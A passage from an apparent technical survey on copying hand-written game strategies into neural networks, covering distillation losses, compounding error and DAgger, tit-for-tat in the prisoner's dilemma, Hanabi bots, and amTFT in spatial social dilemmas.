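
The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. With τ(a | s) as the teacher's probability of action a in situation s, the cross-entropy in that situation is

H(s; θ) = −Σ_a τ(a | s) log π(a | s; θ),

and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(s; θ) = Σ_a τ(a | s) log [τ(a | s) / π(a | s; θ)].

The experimenter averages either loss over the training situations. The two losses differ only by a term that depends on the teacher alone, so on a fixed set of situations they have the same gradient with respect to the student's weights. For a deterministic teacher, both reduce to −log π(a* | s; θ), where a* is the teacher's action. This loss is about 0.01 when the student gives a* a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01.

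In the deterministic case, a loss of L in one situation corresponds to a total variation distance of 1 − exp(−L), and the average distance over many situations is at most 1 − exp(−average loss). An average loss of 0.01 on the distribution D therefore guarantees that the student represents the teacher on D to within ε = 0.01.

The choice of loss matters more when the teacher chooses some actions at random. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with some probability, say 1/3. Training with cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities moves the student towards cooperating a third of the time after a defection. If the experimenter records only the teacher's most probable action, the student learns to defect after every defection, which is plain tit-for-tat. Swapping the teacher and student in the cross-entropy has the same effect. Czarnecki and colleagues show that the swapped loss favours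 a student that always takes the teacher's most probable action.

Rusu and colleagues compared three losses on four Atari games, using students with the same architecture as the teacher. KL divergence produced the best students in all four. On Breakout, these students reached 95% of the teacher's score, compared with 78% for students that learned only the teacher's best action and 34% for students that minimised the squared difference between their reward estimates and the teacher's. The last group did reduce that difference, but the estimates for the best action and the next best are often so close that a small error can change which ranks first. An experimenter who copies a strategy into a Q-learner should therefore train its ranking of actions through the softmax, instead of inventing reward estimates for it to match.

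Rusu and colleagues first had to convert their teachers' reward estimates into probabilities. They divided the estimates by a "temperature" of 0.01, which makes the highest one dominate. A hand-written teacher doesn't need this conversion because it outputs its action or probabilities directly.

### Compounding error and dataset aggregation

A student's mistakes influence the situations it meets next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard analysis of this problem. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the situations that the teacher meets. If J denotes the expected total cost, then

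J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε.

The probability that the student makes a mistake while still on the teacher's path is at most Tε. After that mistake, it may face unfamiliar situations and incur the maximum loss at each of up to T remaining steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound of T²ε allows an extra loss of 100, which is complete failure. In some problems, the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

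Their remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which works as follows:

1. The teacher plays some games, and the student trains on its actions.
2. The student plays, perhaps with the teacher choosing some of the moves.
3. The teacher states what it would have done in each situation that came up.
4. The experimenter adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains the student on everything, and returns to step 2.

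After several rounds, the experimenter keeps the version that does best on validation games. If ε is now the student's rate of disagreement in the situations it reaches itself, the bound becomes

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε,

where u is the most that a single wrong move can add to the total cost if the teacher plays from then on. If the teacher can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only linearly with T. If it cannot, u may itself be proportional to T, and the bound is as weak as before.

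The experimenter should keep rewards out of this stage. Czarnecki and colleagues construct an example in which a student oscillates forever when it learns from reward while also copying a teacher on the student's own trajectories. In that example, the teacher distinguishes two states that look the same to the student.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic bound is often too pessimistic. They train with cross-entropy on the recorded actions and analyse whole games instead of single moves. With n recorded games, the statistical difference between the student's games and the teacher's shrinks in proportion to 1/n, however long the games are. For a deterministic teacher and a single network that plays every round, the total reward lost then grows linearly with the length of the game, and querying the teacher does not improve on this in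 general. The quadratic bound is still the usual textbook warning, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) repeats it for language models that carry out long tasks.

Their main results assume that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher's policy exactly. A capacity test cannot assume this, because it is what the test is meant to find out. Experiments by Song and colleagues suggest that the assumption matters. Their students saw only the last three images, while the experts saw the full state, and games lasted between 50 and 450 steps. The cloned students' shortfall grew strongly with the length of the game, while the DAgger students' shortfall grew more weakly. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on length in similar tasks where the student could represent the expert. Song and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between expert and student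 may be a more fundamental cause of compounding error than a shortage of data.

A copy of tit-for-tat can do worse in longer games even though its network can represent the strategy, so an experimenter can't detect a lack of capacity just by checking for that decline.

### Two copies that err on 1% of moves

Cooperation between two copies of tit-for-tat decays if each independently plays the wrong move with probability 1%, as the example of the two logistic units showed. The probability c_t that a given player cooperates in round t follows the same rule as there:

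c_t = 0.01 + 0.98 c_{t−1}.

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

c_t − ½ = 0.98 (c_{t−1} − ½).

The distance from ½ therefore shrinks by 2% per round. In the first round c₁ is 0.99, so the distance is 0.49, or ½ × 0.98, and it follows that

c_t = (1 + 0.98^t) / 2.

By round 100, 0.98^t has fallen to about 0.13, and each player cooperates with about 57% probability. Over the first 100 rounds, 0.98^t averages 0.425, so the average cooperation rate is about 71%.

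The payoff also depends on how often the two players' moves coincide. Player A's move in round t goes back to B's move in round t − 1, A's in round t − 2, and so on. B's move in round t goes back to the other half of the moves, namely A's in round t − 1 and B's in round t − 2. The two chains never touch, so the players' moves in the same round are independent. With the usual payoffs, a player's expected score in a round is

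3c² + 5c(1 − c) + (1 − c)² = 1 + 3c − c².

Inserting c_t and averaging over 100 rounds gives about 2.62 points per round, compared with 3 for two perfect copies.

Both players choose the same action as tit-for-tat in 99% of situations throughout. This is also true of the situations they visit, because tit-for-tat would retaliate there too. The players can therefore match tit-for-tat closely and still fail to cooperate, even if the experimenter measures agreement in the situations they visit.

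Ross and colleagues mention a case from sequence prediction with the same mathematics. A predictor that has to rely on its own previous outputs, and errs at a rate of ε, makes on average

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + ½

mistakes in T steps. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 28.7, which is also the expected number of defections by each copy of tit-for-tat.

Dataset aggregation would not solve the problem. After one accidental defection, two perfect tit-for-tat players take turns defecting for the rest of the game, so labeling these rounds with tit-for-tat's moves only teaches the student to continue the pattern. The player that slipped defects in about half of the remaining rounds. If each of its defections adds 1 to the loss, u is about T/2, and the bound uTε again grows with the square of T.

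The experimenter can make errors rarer or choose a more forgiving teacher. An error rate of 0.02% would keep the average over 100 rounds at about 2.99, but confirming it with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 test situations without a disagreement, compared with 300 for a 1% rate. With a more forgiving teacher, the average stays high even at a 1% error rate. Two copies of Pavlov average about 2.95, because after an accidental defection both defect once and then return to cooperation. Pavlov's weakness is that it cooperates in every second round against a constant defector. Two copies of generous tit-for-tat that forgive a third of defections average about 2.97.

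Errors can do even more damage in a harvesting game. In the version with separate patches, suppose a copy leaves a patch's last apple alone 99% of the time. After 69 opportunities to take it, the patch has a 0.99⁶⁹ chance of surviving, or about one half. If such opportunities make up one step in ten, the copy could still agree with its teacher on 99.9% of all steps.

### What to measure

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, separate a student's fidelity, meaning how well it matches its teacher, from its performance on the task. They measure fidelity by the average KL divergence and by the share of test inputs on which both networks give the same top answer. For n test situations, the second measure is

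agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[student's top action in sᵢ = teacher's top action in sᵢ],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Agreement needs at least two sets of situations. One is a fixed sample that includes defections by others, and the other comes from games that the student itself plays. The experimenter should report the results separately for situations in which the teacher cooperates and those in which it retaliates or holds back, because the more common kind would otherwise dominate the average.

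Top-action agreement also doesn't measure how often the student plays an action other than its most likely one. The single logistic unit from the previous section scores 100% on this measure, but errs on 1% of moves when it samples actions from its output probabilities. If the student samples its actions in play, the experimenter should also sample them when measuring agreement.

The self-play score shows whether copies can sustain cooperation with each other. Since two constant cooperators also earn 3 points per round, the experimenter needs to test the student against defectors as well. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat earns nothing in the first of 100 rounds and 1 point in each of the others. The following figures are based on the payoffs and the 1% example, with actions drawn as they are in play.

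| Student | Agreement with tit-for-tat after cooperation | Agreement after defection | Self-play score per round | Score per round against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 100% | 100% | 3.00 | 0.99 |
| Copy with 1% errors | 99% | 99% | 2.62 | 0.98 |
| Always cooperates | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 0.00 |

The copy with errors fails only the self-play test, while the constant cooperator passes that test but fails against the defector. The next section describes copies of players for the card game Hanabi, among which agreement and score also diverge.

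To measure the return to cooperation, the experimenter lets two copies play each other, forces one to defect once, and records the rounds that follow. The correct result depends on the teacher. A faithful copy of tit-for-tat should never return to steady cooperation, while a copy of Pavlov should do so after one round of mutual defection. This test can tell apart strategies that play identically when neither player defects. The measure of similarity to tit-for-tat that Barnett and Burden use for agents in continued training can also do this.

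The student may also score well because it has memorised sequences of moves. Rusu and colleagues worried about this because many Atari games are almost deterministic, so they started their test games from positions that professional human players had reached. In the prisoner's dilemma, the experimenter can let two other strategies play the first 20 rounds, give the student that history as if it were its own, and have the student play the remaining rounds.

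### Controls

One control is a student that cannot play the teacher's strategy. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, is a suitable teacher. Suppose its opponent cooperates or defects with equal probability each round, and a student without memory sees only the opponent's last move. After a cooperation, cooperating is always right. After a defection, the right move depends on the round before, which the student cannot see, so any choice is right half the time. The student can therefore reach at most 75% agreement with the teacher. If it scores higher, the situations or inputs contain information the student should not have.

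Such leaks are easy to create. If the student also receives the teacher's own last move, the limit rises to 87.5%, because that move partly reveals what the opponent did in earlier rounds. Tit-for-two-tats defected in the last round only if the opponent had defected in both of the rounds before it.

If the student fails to copy the strategy, training a wider one, with more units per layer but the same inputs and memory, helps to explain why. If the wider student succeeds with the same data and training, the original may be too small, although wider networks can also be easier to train. If both fail in the same way, the cause is more likely to be a missing input, poor data or a bug.

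The experimenter should also train every student from several seeds, which determine its random starting weights and the order of its data. A single successful run shows that the network can represent the strategy, provided the experimenter selects the best run first and then confirms its success on new situations. The share of successful runs shows how reliably imitation finds the strategy. If each run has a 10% chance of success, ten runs will all fail about 35% of the time, and reducing that risk below 5% takes 29 runs.

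The experimenter can check the imitation procedure by having the student copy another network of the same architecture, whose behavior the student can certainly represent. Stanton and colleagues did this with a small image classifier and reached over 99% agreement once the student had enough examples, although larger networks fell well short. If the student fails this check, its failure to copy tit-for-tat is only weak evidence that it lacks the capacity to represent the strategy.

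They also compare each student with one trained the same way on a different teacher, since two students may agree simply because both are good. In the prisoner's dilemma, a perfect copy of Pavlov can serve as the comparison. It agrees with tit-for-tat in every round of mutual cooperation, but in only half the situations when the four outcomes of the last round are equally common. If a supposed copy of tit-for-tat agrees with it no more often than that on the balanced set, the copy has learned to cooperate without learning when tit-for-tat retaliates.

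## Experiments that copied hand-written strategies into networks

Researchers have trained networks to reproduce tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and hand-written programs for the card game Hanabi, but for purposes other than testing whether the networks could represent these strategies. In most cases, the network that learned the strategy by copying was not the one that had failed to learn it from reward.

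### A network that predicts a tit-for-tat player

In *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players* (1998), Makoto Taiji and Takashi Ikegami gave each player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma a small recurrent network that takes the player's own last move as input and predicts the opponent's next move. The player uses the network to predict how the opponent would respond to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of the player's next ten moves, then picks its next move from the sequence with the highest score. The player learns only to predict the opponent, using the opponent's recorded moves, so this is not reinforcement learning of a policy.

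The network's outputs in round n are

z_i(n) = g(w_i y(n) + v_i),

where g is the logistic function and y(n) is the player's move, coded as 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection. The output z₀ is the prediction, and the others (two or four of them) serve as memory. The weights w_i and v_i are not fixed. In each round, the network computes them from its memory outputs in the round before. After every round, the network trains again on the whole history for 200 to 400 steps, and in most runs an error made k rounds ago counts 0.9^k as much as the latest one. The last ten rounds therefore carry about 65% of the weight.

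Against fixed opponents this worked well. The player first made a short series of prescribed moves, and after 100 rounds a network with two memory outputs reproduced tit-for-tat perfectly. This worked for almost any opening series except extreme ones, such as constant cooperation or constant defection, which reveal only one side of the strategy. Another network learned tit-for-two-tats perfectly within 90 rounds. The player then used what the network had learned to exploit the opponent by alternating between defection and cooperation. Tit-for-two-tats never punishes this pattern, which earns an average of 4 points per round with the usual payoffs.

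These results are some evidence that the network can represent tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats. If it received the opponent's last move as input and its output determined a player's moves, the player would follow one of those strategies. Only tit-for-two-tats is much of a test of capacity, because it requires memory.

Taiji and Ikegami then had two such players play each other. Both networks started with a model of the opponent as a tit-for-tat player, which they had learned from 20 prescribed rounds. After about ten rounds the models had become indistinct, and defections grew more frequent until both players defected permanently. In the runs shown, this took 210 rounds with four memory outputs and 90 with two. They attribute the difference to the smaller network oversimplifying the opponent and settling sooner on the model of a constant defector. Only one run is shown for each size, so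 chance could also account for some of the difference.

They blame the collapse on the training steps. Because each step has a finite size, retraining can shift the model away from tit-for-tat even when the opponent has done what the model predicted. A small shift is enough to change the player's behaviour because, with the usual payoffs, the best ten-move plan against tit-for-tat earns 32 points if it starts with cooperation and 31 if it starts with defection. If the model fails to predict even one retaliation, defecting first looks better.

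When the researchers modelled opponents with finite-state machines (small diagrams of states and transitions) instead of networks, several cooperative outcomes became stable. They attribute this to a player being able to stop learning once its model is nearly perfect, and they suggest that the same rule would work for networks. This also suggests that the training procedure was why the networks failed to sustain cooperation, since they had represented tit-for-tat at the start.

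No network in the experiment both chooses moves and learns from reward, so the mutual defection differs from the failure that a capacity test is meant to explain, even though the outcome looks the same.

### Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test for learning agents. Two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. They see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint identifies all of one partner's cards of a given colour or rank and uses up one of eight shared tokens, while a discard usually recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit. It scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores 0 if it loses all its lives.

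Hanabi is not a social dilemma, because the players share one score and nobody can gain at a partner's expense, but coordination can still fail. There are too few hints to identify every card, so good teams rely on conventions, such as treating a hinted card as ready to play. A player gains nothing by choosing hints carefully if partners ignore them, or by acting on hints that were chosen carelessly. When a team does neither, no player can improve the result alone, as with two constant defectors.

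Hanabi players share one score, so if learners do badly in a capacity test, it cannot be because the reward favours selfish play.

### Hand-written programs against learning agents

Bard and colleagues compared several hand-written programs with networks trained by reward. Of the hand-written programs, SmartBot tracks what every player can infer from the hints, and WTFWThat encodes information for all partners in each hint. Among the trained networks, Rainbow is a Q-learning agent with a feedforward network, and the Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent (ACHA) has a recurrent network that outputs both a policy and an estimate of future reward. The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) explicitly calculates what the players' actions reveal about their cards.

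Later learners did better. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019) report scores for the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, and Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022) list the best results they knew of for any kind of player in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*

| Player | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
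| SmartBot (hand-written) | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| WTFWThat (hand-written) | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| Rainbow (learned) | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| ACHA (learned) | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| BAD (learned) | 23.92 | – | – | – |
| SAD (learned, late 2019) | 24.08 | 23.99 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| Best with search during play (2022) | 24.62 | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |

In the original comparison, BAD was the only learner to beat the best hand-written program in two-player games, and no learner came close in five-player games. Each ACHA agent trained for 20 billion turns, so the shortfall was not due to a lack of experience. Within a year, SAD had cut the five-player gap from about 8 points to 2. Grooten and colleagues explain that SAD agents make random moves during training to explore, but tell each other which move they would have preferred, so the random moves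 do not mislead their partners.

By 2022, a learned strategy combined with search held the two-player record, while WTFWThat combined with search still held the records for three to five players. Without search, the two-player strategy in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) averaged 24.23, about the same as an earlier learned strategy at 24.29. Newer systems may have changed these standings.

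Bard and colleagues ran 50 independent ACHA trainings of the same network on the two-player game, with the same settings and without copying in any of the hand-written programs. About a third of the runs were stuck below 15 points, while the ten best all scored 20 or more. The best runs show that some weights let this network play a 20-point strategy, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the low scores.

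Grooten and colleagues obtained a similar result in a simplified game where players see their own cards. They used different algorithms to train policy networks with the same inputs, outputs and number of layers. Vanilla policy gradient, a basic method, averaged 23.72 points, while the more elaborate proximal policy optimization (PPO) averaged only 20.66. It is therefore unlikely that PPO scored lower because its policy network was too small. However, players don't need hints in this version, so the result provides little evidence about conventions.

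Such comparisons show only the score that the best run reached. The ACHA runs don't show whether the network could play five-player Hanabi as well as WTFWThat. Rainbow is even harder to judge because its runs all ended up with similar strategies and scores, as one would expect if the network had reached its limit. Bard and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the network has no memory. It receives the current state of the game and the last action, but no earlier history. They also suggest that all runs may in effect start learning from the same estimates, because nearly every game early in training ends in a score of 0. Training Rainbow's network to imitate SmartBot would help to decide between these explanations.

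### The Hanabi Open Agent Dataset

Sarmasi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *HOAD*, trained networks to imitate seven hand-written two-player programs and Rainbow. The programs came from different sources and could not play each other directly. The team recorded the deck order and every move in 500,000 games of each, then replayed the games in software released by Bard and colleagues, which encoded each situation as 658 binary inputs. They then trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain feedforward network, to predict the program's move. The last column below is the difference between the two scores.

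| Teacher | Teacher's score | Copy's score | Action agreement | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplebot | 16.9 | 16.8 | 99.7% | 0.1 |
| Valuebot | 19.8 | 18.0 | 92.0% | 1.8 |
| Holmesbot | 20.8 | 14.7 | 90.3% | 6.1 |
| Outer | 14.5 | 14.1 | 66.7% | 0.4 |
| Iggi | 17.0 | 16.2 | 90.9% | 0.8 |
| Piers | 17.3 | 15.9 | 85.8% | 1.4 |
| Rainbow | 18.5 | 18.1 | 77.5% | 0.4 |
| Van den Bergh | 14.0 | 10.5 | 81.2% | 3.5 |

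A feedforward network clearly succeeded in copying Simplebot, which plays only cards that it can identify as playable and gives hints only about playable cards. The network can evidently represent this convention in the situations that Simplebot reaches. But reward training had already produced a better player, Rainbow, so there was no failure of reward training for this copy to help explain.

Valuebot and Holmesbot both score higher than Rainbow, which was trained by reward and scores 18.5, but the networks that copy them score only 18.0 and 14.7. The argument from a successful copy needs a copy that outscores a network trained by reward, and in this comparison none does. The comparison also depends on the choice of Rainbow run. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, trained five Rainbow agents that scored between 17.8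 and 19.2, while the best run of Bard and colleagues reached 20.64, almost as much as Holmesbot.

The weaker copies do not show that the networks lacked capacity. Rainbow is itself a feedforward network with 658 binary inputs, so a network of this general kind can play its strategy, but the copy matched only 77.5% of Rainbow's moves. The reason could be the size of the copying network, its training, or randomness in the recorded play. Any of these could also have lowered the accuracy of the Holmesbot copy. A missing input is a less obvious explanation for Holmesbot, because its deductions use hints, discards and the partner's hand, which are all in the input.

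How often a copy matches its teacher's moves is a poor guide to how many points it loses here. Iggi's copy and Holmesbot's copy match their teachers almost equally often, but Iggi's loses 0.8 points and Holmesbot's loses 6.1. Outer's copy disagrees with its teacher on a third of moves but loses only 0.4 points. Outer gives hints and discards partly at random, so even a copy that had learned its exact probabilities would often fail to predict its actual move.

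Mistakes are probably more harmful with Holmesbot's strategy because it risks the team's lives. A few wrong plays can turn a good game into a score of 0. If the copy played as well as its teacher in all other games, losing 29% of games this way would explain the whole difference.

Games between different copies fit this explanation. Holmesbot's copy averaged 14.7 points when it played with itself, but 17.6 or 18.3 with Valuebot's copy, depending on which started. It had therefore learned more of the game than its score with itself suggests. The copies learned only from the original bots' games, so compounding error may have lowered their scores further.

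Sarmasi and colleagues copied hand-written strategies into networks to get a varied set of partners that could all play each other. In *Meta-Learning Action Conventions in Ad-Hoc Hanabi*, Sarmasi (2021) calls the copies "neural replicas" and uses them to train agents to learn an unfamiliar partner's conventions from ten games. An inexact copy with a consistent style is good enough for that purpose. Testing whether Rainbow's network can represent the strategies of Valuebot and Holmesbot would require closer copies, made in that exact network.

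### The same bots as partners for reward training

Canaan and colleagues used seven of the same hand-written programs as training partners. They rewrote the programs for the software that Rainbow runs in and trained new copies of Rainbow's network by reward, each with one program as its partner throughout. The network trained with Iggi scored 11.0 points in games with Iggi. Two Iggis score about 15.8 together, so the network would have done much better by playing Iggi's own strategy.

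The imitation results make it plausible that Rainbow's network could have played well with Iggi, since a feedforward copy of Iggi scored 16.2 with itself. Canaan and colleagues found more direct evidence when they trained another instance of Rainbow's network with a partner drawn at random from all seven programs in each game. It scored 16.3 with Iggi, even though only about a seventh of its training was with Iggi. The architecture can therefore play well with Iggi, but training with Iggi alone did not find suitable weights in the 27.5 million steps allowed. Canaan and colleagues suspect that Iggi is too predictable to expose a learner to enough different situations.

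The network trained only with Iggi scored just 0.37 when it played with itself. Iggi never plays a card it is unsure of, so a careless hint to Iggi does little harm, but a partner that trusts hints will lose lives because of the same mistake. As with constant cooperation against tit-for-tat, we can't tell from the score with one fixed partner whether the network can play that partner's strategy.

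### CloneBot and SmartBot

Lerer and colleagues trained a network called CloneBot to imitate a player that chooses moves by search, in an attempt to get the benefit of search with less computation. The player uses the simpler form of their search. For each legal move, it simulates many ways the game could continue if everyone followed an agreed strategy from then on, and compares the average scores. It departs from the agreed strategy only if another move averages at least 0.05 points more. With SmartBot as the agreed strategy, this search raises the two-player average from 22.99 to 24.21, but one game takes about two hours on a single processor core.

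CloneBot has two recurrent layers of 128 units and learned from 1.3 million games. It scored 23.32, which beats SmartBot and closes about a quarter of the gap between SmartBot and CloneBot's teacher. At first sight, the network appears to have learned a strong hand-written strategy and improved on it.

However, CloneBot receives SmartBot's move as an input, both in training and in play. A network that copied this input to its output would score 22.99 without learning anything about how SmartBot chooses its moves. Lerer and colleagues call the input crucial, presumably because the network can use SmartBot's move when SmartBot's rules are hard to approximate. They don't report a score for a network trained without the input, which a test of capacity would need.

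The training objective also differs from ordinary policy distillation. In a situation s, it maximises

Σ_a π(a | s; θ) Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the average score that the search found for move a. This rewards the network for choosing any good move, whether or not the teacher chose it. Lerer and colleagues found that it produced a stronger player than cross-entropy on the teacher's moves, which forces the network to distinguish between moves of nearly identical value. For a strong player this is sensible, but it means that CloneBot's score does not measure how faithfully it copies anyone.

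SmartBot would be hard to use as a teacher for dataset aggregation, which needs a teacher that can choose a move in every situation the student reaches. SmartBot crashed when Bard and colleagues paired it with ACHA, because ACHA made moves that SmartBot assumes no partner will make. An experimenter would first have to decide what SmartBot should do after a partner's mistake.

The two-player game may no longer be the best place for the test, because not all learned players fail at it now. Lerer and colleagues trained a feedforward network with three layers of 512 units by reward alone, and it averaged 23.45, more than SmartBot. This result does not settle what Rainbow's own network can represent, because the two networks had different inputs and training rewards.

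### Hat-guessing programs

With more players, the best hand-written strategies rely on a trick from puzzles in which people must guess the colour of their own hats. In five-player Hanabi, a program called HatBot assigns each partner a recommendation to play or discard one of four cards. The eight possible recommendations are numbered 0 to 7. The player giving the hint adds the four partners' numbers, divides by 8, and communicates the remainder through the choice of hint. There are eight kinds of hint, one for each possible remainder, because a hint can name a colour or a rank and can go to any of four partners.

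Suppose the four numbers are 3, 6, 1 and 4. They add up to 14, so the remainder after dividing by 8 is 6. The first partner sees the other three hands and works out that their numbers add up to 11. The only number from 0 to 7 that gives a remainder of 6 when added to 11 is 3, so this partner knows its recommendation. The other three do the same, so all four partners learn their recommendations from one hint. WTFWThat uses a related code that transmits information about the cards themselves.

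Neither Sarmasi and colleagues nor Lerer and colleagues copied a hat-guessing program into a network. Lerer and colleagues only added search to one such program, WTFWThat, which raised its five-player score from 24.89 to 24.94. Copying a hat-guessing program into ACHA's network would be far more informative than copying Simplebot again, because ACHA scored 8 points less than WTFWThat in the five-player game. Rainbow's network would be a poor choice for this test, because several players may act between a hint and the turn of the player who has to use it, and Rainbow's input includes only the last of those actions.

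A failed copy would be hard to interpret, because the network might be able to represent the strategy even if gradient descent couldn't find it. With two possible recommendations instead of eight, the code would be a parity rule, and gradient descent can struggle to learn parities. But adding four numbers is a much smaller problem than the parities in the hardness proofs, so imitation might well succeed. It would help to train the student first on the sum alone, with the four recommendations as inputs, and only then on complete hands.

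## Hand-coded reciprocity in harvesting and other spatial games

Hanabi players have no reason to exploit each other, so copying a Hanabi program doesn't test whether a network can retaliate. A reciprocal player in Harvest has to leave enough apples to regrow, judge over many steps whether others do the same, make sure they gain nothing by overharvesting, and then go back to harvesting with restraint. Researchers have built agents that do much of this in spatial games, usually by training networks to cooperate and to defect, then writing a rule by hand that switches between the two.

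### What a reciprocal harvester has to see and remember

Restraint in harvesting depends mostly on what the agent can see. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, an agent in most of its games sees an area of 11 × 11 cells, with nine rows ahead of it, one row behind and five columns on either side. An apple's regrowth depends on the 12 cells within a distance of 2. All 12 are visible when the apple is directly in front of the agent, but four are out of view when it is directly behind. A network without memory can therefore check whether an apple is safe to take, as long as the agent walks forwards onto it.

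Judging other players is harder, because a picture of a thin field does not show who thinned it, and a rival may have stripped a patch out of view. The harm done by taking an apple also depends on its surroundings. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, score each apple that an agent takes by the number of other apples within two steps of it, up to a maximum of 3. They add up the agent's scores, multiplying each by 0.95 for every apple the agent has taken since, so an apple taken 14 apples ago gets about half the weight of the latest. A network that judges a rival this way has to detect each apple the rival takes, count the apples near it and keep a running total.

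Punishment is also more complicated than in the prisoner's dilemma, where every round offers the same payoffs. A harvester that retaliates by taking a patch's last apple destroys the patch permanently, even if it later forgives the rival. Temporarily removing the rival with the beam does less lasting damage.

### Two trained policies and a written switch

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built an agent called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) for two games. In Coins, two players move around a 5 × 5 board on which coins in either player's colour appear. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The second game is a version of Pong in which a player who scores earns 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so the players' combined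 total is highest if neither scores.

Networks rewarded only for their own points learned to take every coin in the coin game and to play to win in Pong. Networks rewarded for the sum of both players' points learned to take only their own coins, and in Pong to hit the ball gently back and forth. Within each game, both rewards used the same network design, so that design can represent both cooperative and selfish behaviour.

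The written rule decides which policy amTFT follows. After each step, it compares the partner's action a with the action a_C that the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place. The partner's gain from deviating, called the debit, is

D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_C),

where Q is the partner's expected future reward if both players cooperate from the next step on. The agent estimates D by simulating many continuations of the game, half of them starting with a and half with a_C. It adds up the debits, and when the total passes a threshold it plays the defecting policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, with α above 1, and then resets the total and cooperates again.

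If the partner gains 1 point by stealing a coin and earns 0.1 points less per step under mutual defection than under cooperation, then with α = 2 the punishment has to last more than 20 steps. amTFT returns to cooperation after k steps whatever the partner does in the meantime, whereas tit-for-tat would wait for the partner to cooperate first.

The table gives each player's average points per game of Coins. "Grim" uses the same two policies, but defects forever once the partner takes any action other than a_C.

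| Player | With a cooperator | With a defector | With amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Defector | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |
| Grim | 109 | 2 | 33 |

A partner of amTFT earned about twice as much by cooperating as by defecting, and two amTFT agents earned nearly as much as two cooperators. A constant defector still gained at amTFT's expense because amTFT kept trying to cooperate. Grim played almost exactly like the defector, even with a cooperator, because it treated harmless differences in movement as defection. Players often have several equally good routes to a coin, so a spatial version of tit-for-tat has to judge an action by its effect on the players' rewards.

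The results in Pong are less convincing. On average, two amTFT agents lost 2 points each, while two defectors lost 7 each. Lerer and Peysakhovich report that amTFT's partner gained 2.5 points by cooperating instead of defecting, but in their full tournament results the partner scores about −4 either way.

They also prove that cooperating is the best reply to an ideal amTFT agent while it cooperates, if the partner always has enough to lose. In every state, the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection must exceed the largest possible gain from one deviation, divided by the discount factor. Harvest may not meet this condition. On a nearly empty field, the next apples are so far in the future that the threat of losing them may not deter the partner from taking the last one.

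The policy networks in both games have no memory. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that players who see only the current picture cannot maintain cooperation in these games, because the picture does not show what the partner did earlier. The selfish networks therefore could not have learned reciprocity under any training. amTFT stores its memory outside the networks, as the running total and a countdown of the remaining punishment steps.

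But adding memory might not have been enough. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained policies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma that received both players' last moves and could represent tit-for-tat and Pavlov. Each game started as if both players had just cooperated. Even so, two learners cooperated reliably only when the temptation to defect was so small that the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

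### Learners that play with amTFT

Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained new selfish learners in Coins, each with a partner that followed a fixed policy. Learners paired with a cooperator or a defector learned to take all the coins, though this took much longer with a defector, which left them few coins to learn from. Learners paired with amTFT learned to cooperate, and both players scored more than when the fixed partner was a defector. The experiment did not work in Pong, where the training algorithm was unstable at the settings needed for a learner to give enough weight to later punishment.

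The result shows that selfish training can produce cooperative behaviour in Coins when the partner makes cooperation rewarding. Like Sandholm and Crites's experiments pairing learners with tit-for-tat, it does not show that the learners could play their partner's strategy.

### Networks that recognise or imitate cooperation

A network can also take over the job of judging the partner, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*. In their Fruit Gathering game, two players collect apples and can remove each other from play for 20 steps by hitting the other twice with a beam. They trained a cooperative policy π_C and a defecting policy π_D, and mixed the two policies' action probabilities to get degrees of cooperation in between:

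π_w = w π_C + (1 − w) π_D.

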